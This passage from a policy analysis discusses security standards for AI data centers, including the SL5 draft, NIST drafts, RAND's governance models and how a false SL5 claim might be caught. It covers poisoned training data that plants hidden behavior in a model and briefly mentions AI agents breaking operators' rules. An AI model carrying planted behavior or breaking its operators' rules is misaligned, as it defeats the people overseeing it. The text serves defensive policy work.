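Buildings, by contrast, outlast several generations of chips. A new rack may use more power, need liquid cooling or have different cable openings, so a shielded enclosure that passed its test with the old rack may not fit the new one. Builders can leave spare power, cooling and floor space, but they can't predict every requirement. IAPS argues that building security in at the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only option. That is probably true of shielded walls, but less so of equipment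 that depends on the exact shape of a rack, which a company would do better to order with the chips.

### Screening incoming data

Training data, prompts, code, images and software settings can all carry attacks on an AI model. For example, a document in the training data might give a model a hidden behavior. Under the SL5 draft, all such content therefore goes through the same staging, screening and quarantine as patches.

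People then review all the quarantined data or a sample of it. A sample may be unavoidable because even a low error rate can create too much work. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of 100 million documents, reviewers have 100,000 harmless documents to examine. At one minute each, that would take one person more than 200 working days. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce the work but let more attacks through. The draft lets each company set the threshold and calls for stricter screening of riskier material, such as training data and code that runs the infrastructure.

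Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that reliable detection "remains an open research problem". Even a detector that caught 99% of hostile documents would miss ten in every thousand, and a skilled attacker could keep changing a document until it passed. Human reviewers don't solve this, because they mostly see what the detector has flagged. The draft also doesn't specify how to test or certify a screening system.

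It therefore requires the company to record which version of the detector screened each piece of data, so that the company can rescan old data after a major improvement. The company must also keep samples of the attacks it finds and use them to improve its defenses.

A new scan may find hostile data that the company has already used for training. Deleting the file doesn't remove its effect on the weights, so the company would need to identify the models trained on it, then test or retrain them. Guo and Tomlinson want operators to keep records that trace data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights. Recording which files went into which training run is feasible, but measuring the effect of one document among billions is much harder.

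Until poisoned data is easier to detect, a company can reduce its risk by taking in only the data it needs, preferring sources it knows, and training less important models on new data first. These steps would not stop an attacker who had poisoned a trusted source years earlier.

### Revising the standard

The SL5 Task Force sensibly started with the measures that take longest to prepare. It can add rules on passwords or patch deadlines later with little delay to anyone, whereas a missing rule on shielding could leave a company with an unsuitable building. But this order means companies have to make their most expensive decisions using the least mature version of the standard.

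IAPS instead suggests starting with a standard based on current good practice and adding protection against state attackers in later versions. This would give companies a standard to comply with sooner. The two approaches are compatible if the early standard at least includes a warning to builders about features they can't add later.

An overlay is fairly easy to revise, because its owner can change a value or guidance without rewriting the underlying control. But it depends on documents that other people revise. The SL5 draft's reference list cites the 2014 edition of CNSSI 1253, although CNSS issued a new one in 2022. The planned mapping to Impact Level 6 also depends on FedRAMP High, which FedRAMP replaced four months after the draft appeared. Someone has to check the overlay each time one of these documents changes.

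NIST revises its own overlays through public drafts and comments. Its supercomputer overlay took about a year to go from draft to final version, long enough for a new generation of accelerators to appear. The task force can move faster but has been less careful about version numbers. Its June 2026 web edition changed the rules on vetting staff but is still called version 0.1, so two companies could both claim to follow version 0.1 while using different rules.

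Every edition of the standard should carry a date and a list of changes. The standard also needs transition rules, so that companies know how long a building or a batch of chips approved under one edition remains acceptable under the next. Urgent changes, such as a ban on a broken encryption method, should take effect within days. A change to the required wall thickness should normally apply only to buildings whose construction has not started.

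## Who writes, checks and enforces the standards

Outsiders can't tell whether a company follows a standard unless someone checks. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires private companies to follow a security standard written for AI data centers. But EU law imposes a general duty to protect the most capable models, California penalizes some false statements about security, and customers can write requirements into contracts.

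### From the Action Plan to SP 800-239

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, in a passage about sites for the military and intelligence agencies. Elsewhere the plan called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy", so private companies had little reason to expect to be required to follow such standards.

NIST published draft SP 800-239 in response on July 27, 2026. The comment period is over, and the next step is a revised or final version. Even the final version will only lay the groundwork for the voluntary guidelines on the computing environment that Guo and Tomlinson have in mind. NIST guidelines of this kind apply to national security systems only if the officials responsible for those systems approve, so the draft doesn't automatically cover the military and intelligence sites that prompted the plan's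 request.

Defense and intelligence officials seem to be involved. The Defense Department's supercomputing program helped NIST organize its July workshop on AI data centers. According to the agenda, the program's staff were to lead the discussion of buildings, power and personnel, and an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was to give the opening remarks.

Tomlinson is at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works with AI developers. He was scheduled to present an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" at the workshop. The agenda gives only the title, but the draft he co-wrote describes a security framework for the entire site as "an ongoing effort", with the computing guidelines as one part. If the two frameworks are the same, CAISI will have to decide which attackers the framework should stop and whether to adopt RAND's levels.

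A separate NIST project, which began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), adapts SP 800-53 to AI systems. Its page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five planned uses. The one closest to a frontier company's needs is a set of controls for AI developers. By October 2026 the page listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI from January 2026, but no full draft of any overlay.

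Voluntary NIST documents can become binding. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, cites SP 800-53 and SP 800-161, which federal contracts now sometimes require. The firm advises companies that comment on NIST drafts, so it has an interest in stressing the drafts' importance, but the precedents are real. The firm also observes that SP 800-239 emphasizes the duties of data center operators more than those of tenants and model owners. If contracts copied that emphasis, a cloud provider could be responsible for protecting a model that its customer won't let it examine.

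### Orders and agreements in 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), did not create a mandate either. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* describes the order's framework for access to advanced models as voluntary. Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence* quotes a clause stating the order does not authorize "any mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Congress could still pass such a requirement, and agencies could demand better security from their suppliers.

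On September 29 the president signed another order, telling agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). In response, NIST renamed its overlay project COSIS, and CAISI now appears in federal documents as CAISSI. NIST left its earlier publications unchanged.

The same day, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the audits are to be internal and external, and that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. The vice president, however, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super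 intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). An external auditor could test a claim about SL5 only with access to the data center and a finished SL5 standard to measure it against.

In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Its ten voluntary practices deal with AI agents that break an operator's rules without being told to by the operator or an attacker. One practice is to notify the government. The document would have been relevant to OpenAI's incident in July, but it is not a standard for data centers.

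Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration in October to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*.

Others would start by treating AI as critical infrastructure, a legal category that includes electricity and water. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (American Security Project, 2026) notes that this designation would trigger federal coordination, but that data centers do not have it. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to make CISA the lead agency. IAPS wants federal incident-reporting rules for critical infrastructure to cover AI data centers. These steps would give the government more information about attacks, but would not by themselves show whether a site's defenses met a standard.

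### What companies have promised

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to stronger security as their models become more capable. The table compares three companies' commitments with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code's security provisions apply to the most capable models.

| Commitment | Attackers covered | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
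| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard | Criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders; not sophisticated insiders or states using novel chains of attacks | Anthropic, which publishes partly redacted risk reports |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | No particular grade of attacker | OpenAI, with auditors it hires |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | Attackers matched to RAND's levels, up to SL4 | Google DeepMind |
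| EU code of practice | Outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the company expects | The European Commission's AI Office |

None of the three companies promises SL5. Google DeepMind recommends roughly SL4 for a model that could fully automate its AI research, while the SL5 Task Force wants SL5 for a company that is only close to that point. OpenAI had not defined the security it would need for models in its highest risk category, and committed to halting their development until it had. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) found that company frameworks also differ in how they measure a model's capabilities, which thresholds trigger more security, and which outside standards they cite.

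The EU code is backed by law. The AI Act requires cybersecurity protection for the most capable models and their physical infrastructure, which would include data centers. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. The act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement starts in August 2026.

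Each company sets its own security goal under the code. It has to consider insiders and non-state attackers, but it can decide how much protection its models need against states. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models, though it would learn more about a data center's security by inspecting the building. A company that claimed SL5 but had only SL3 might still satisfy the code, which doesn't require SL5.

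California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, deals more directly with false claims. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, and it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about complying with that framework. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects certain employees who report serious risks. If a company's framework promised SL5, falsely claiming to have achieved it could be illegal. But the law doesn't provide for inspections, so the state would probably learn of a false claim from an employee or after a theft.

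### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues studied security rules in other industries, including nuclear power, chemicals, health care, electricity and payment cards, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI and cybersecurity. They then sketched four ways to govern AI security.

**Government-enforced rules** would need an act of Congress. A regulator in the Commerce Department would sort models by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to submit security plans, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and undergo inspections and government penetration tests, in which experts try to break in. The regulator could suspend training or impose fines. The sorting rule could go out of date quickly. If better methods let a company build an equally capable model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations instead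 of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the model would fall into a lower tier that doesn't require defenses against nation-state attackers.

**Authorization for federal use** would extend FedRAMP to AI developers. A company would choose an accredited assessor, submit a security plan and get permission to sell its models to agencies. Authorization might last two years, with regular scans during that time. Unlike today's FedRAMP, this program would also cover the environment where the company develops its models.

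**An industry certifying body** would write a standard, accredit auditors and list certified models in a public registry. Companies could choose whether to join, but members would have to accept its findings. It could suspend a certificate and publish the reasons.

**Self-regulation with government help** would let each company choose its own defenses. The government could help write standards, share intelligence about attackers, and give companies access to its penetration testers. It could also open its staff-vetting programs to them, because a company can't vet staff well on its own.

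In their RAND study, Mitch and colleagues consider government enforcement the most secure option and the most burdensome. They think the right choice depends on how dangerous policymakers expect AI to become. They couldn't establish which existing regimes produce the best security, because little data is public, and they interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies.

### Would anyone catch a false SL5 claim?

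Suppose a company announces that its training site meets SL5. Its security plan shows one rate-limited gateway, but an engineer has connected a backup server full of checkpoints to the internet to speed up transfers. A manager knows about the server and has left it out of the plan.

Self-regulation would probably not expose it. The company could choose not to invite government testers, or could tell them to test only the gateway. Mitch and colleagues found that self-assessment worked badly elsewhere. When health officials began auditing medical organizations that had assessed themselves, they found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. A 2019 audit of defense contractors found missing multifactor authentication and poor protection of sensitive information. The Defense Department responded by planning the program of outside assessments that it has since paused.

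An industry auditor would have a better chance, especially if they traced every network cable instead of relying on the company's plans. But the companies being certified would help write the standard, and RAND expects them to keep it fairly lenient to attract members. In the payment card industry, researchers found that some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses still received certificates.

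Among RAND's models, only federal authorization has a tier equivalent to SL5. It reserves that tier for AI models that handle Secret and Top Secret data. An assessor for that tier should look for undeclared connections, but would depend on the assessed company for business and might hesitate to accuse it of hiding a server. A company that claimed SL5 only to investors and never applied for the top tier would avoid the assessment.

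Government enforcement would be the most likely to find the server. Inspectors would compare the security plan with what they saw on site and interview staff separately. Testers from the NSA or CISA could look for undeclared routes, and an employee could report the server confidentially. However, RAND's outline aims only for SL3 and SL4. The server would break the rules at those levels too, but they might allow an accelerator to trust its host, which the SL5 draft prohibits. The regulator would need to add an SL5 tier to check the whole claim.

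| Model | Who checks | Would it find the hidden server? | Could it check the rest of an SL5 claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced rules | Government inspectors and testers | Probably | Only with an added SL5 tier |
| Authorization for federal use | Accredited assessor chosen by the company | Perhaps, if the company applied | Yes, in the top tier |
| Industry certifying body | Accredited auditor | Perhaps | Only if members adopted an SL5 standard |
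| Self-regulation with government help | The company | Probably not | Only if the company invited a full test |

An SL5 claim is much easier to disprove than to confirm. One hidden server would disprove it, but a failed break-in by government testers doesn't prove that a foreign state would fail too. The state might have years to prepare, an altered chip in the building or a spy on the staff. A certificate should therefore list what the assessor tested and when, not just state that the site "meets SL5".

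Penalties also affect whether a company would risk the lie. In RAND's example, fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2% of annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the cap would be $1 billion, which it would reach after 198 days:

($1 billion − $10 million) ÷ $5 million per day = 198 days

A company racing to finish a valuable model might accept the early fines. Suspending its training run would be a much stronger threat.

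### Objections to mandatory standards

Opponents of mandates can fairly argue that the methods are immature. The SL5 draft still leaves basic questions open, such as how much data may leave an enclave and how much shielding a rack needs. A law that set the answers now could force companies to build the wrong things. Regulators can also be slow to correct mistakes. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.

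RAND proposes prescribing only basic controls and setting required outcomes for the rest, so that companies can adopt better methods as they appear. This works when an assessor can measure the outcome, such as a gateway's data rate or guards' response time to an alarm. It works less well for RAND's own example, which requires companies to prevent sophisticated state attackers from reaching the weights. Nobody can measure that directly, so an assessor would have to judge whether the defenses were good enough. A law could instead require specific tests and let the regulator revise them without a new act of Congress.

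Cost is a second concern, particularly for small firms. Many businesses with fewer than 50 employees told researchers that defense security rules kept them out of government contracting. RAND would reduce the burden by giving the strictest duties to developers of the largest models, who can better afford security. But even the lowest tier would require developers to register their models and meet basic standards. Exempting small models would remove much of the objection and lose little protection against the theft of frontier weights.

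Strict rules can also produce paperwork instead of security. Experts told RAND that organizations may treat a detailed standard as a "check-the-box" exercise. Inspections and penetration tests make this harder, but they need skilled staff. At one point, health regulators had only 60 investigators to enforce rules that cover more than a million organizations. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch and could examine each one closely, but it would have to compete with AI companies to hire people who understood both accelerators and foreign intelligence services.

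The electricity industry created voluntary standards after a blackout in 1965, but some companies didn't follow them fully. In 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history, Congress made standards enforceable. AI companies could follow the same path more quickly if the September accord led to audits against a common standard and Congress later made that standard binding. Waiting for a disaster would be riskier for AI than it was for the grid, because nobody can take back a stolen model.

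Even a binding rule may not last. Congress let the legal authority for the chemical security program expire in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce it. A law requiring SL5 sites could likewise expire during the years an AI company spent building one, and its competitors would then no longer have to meet that standard.
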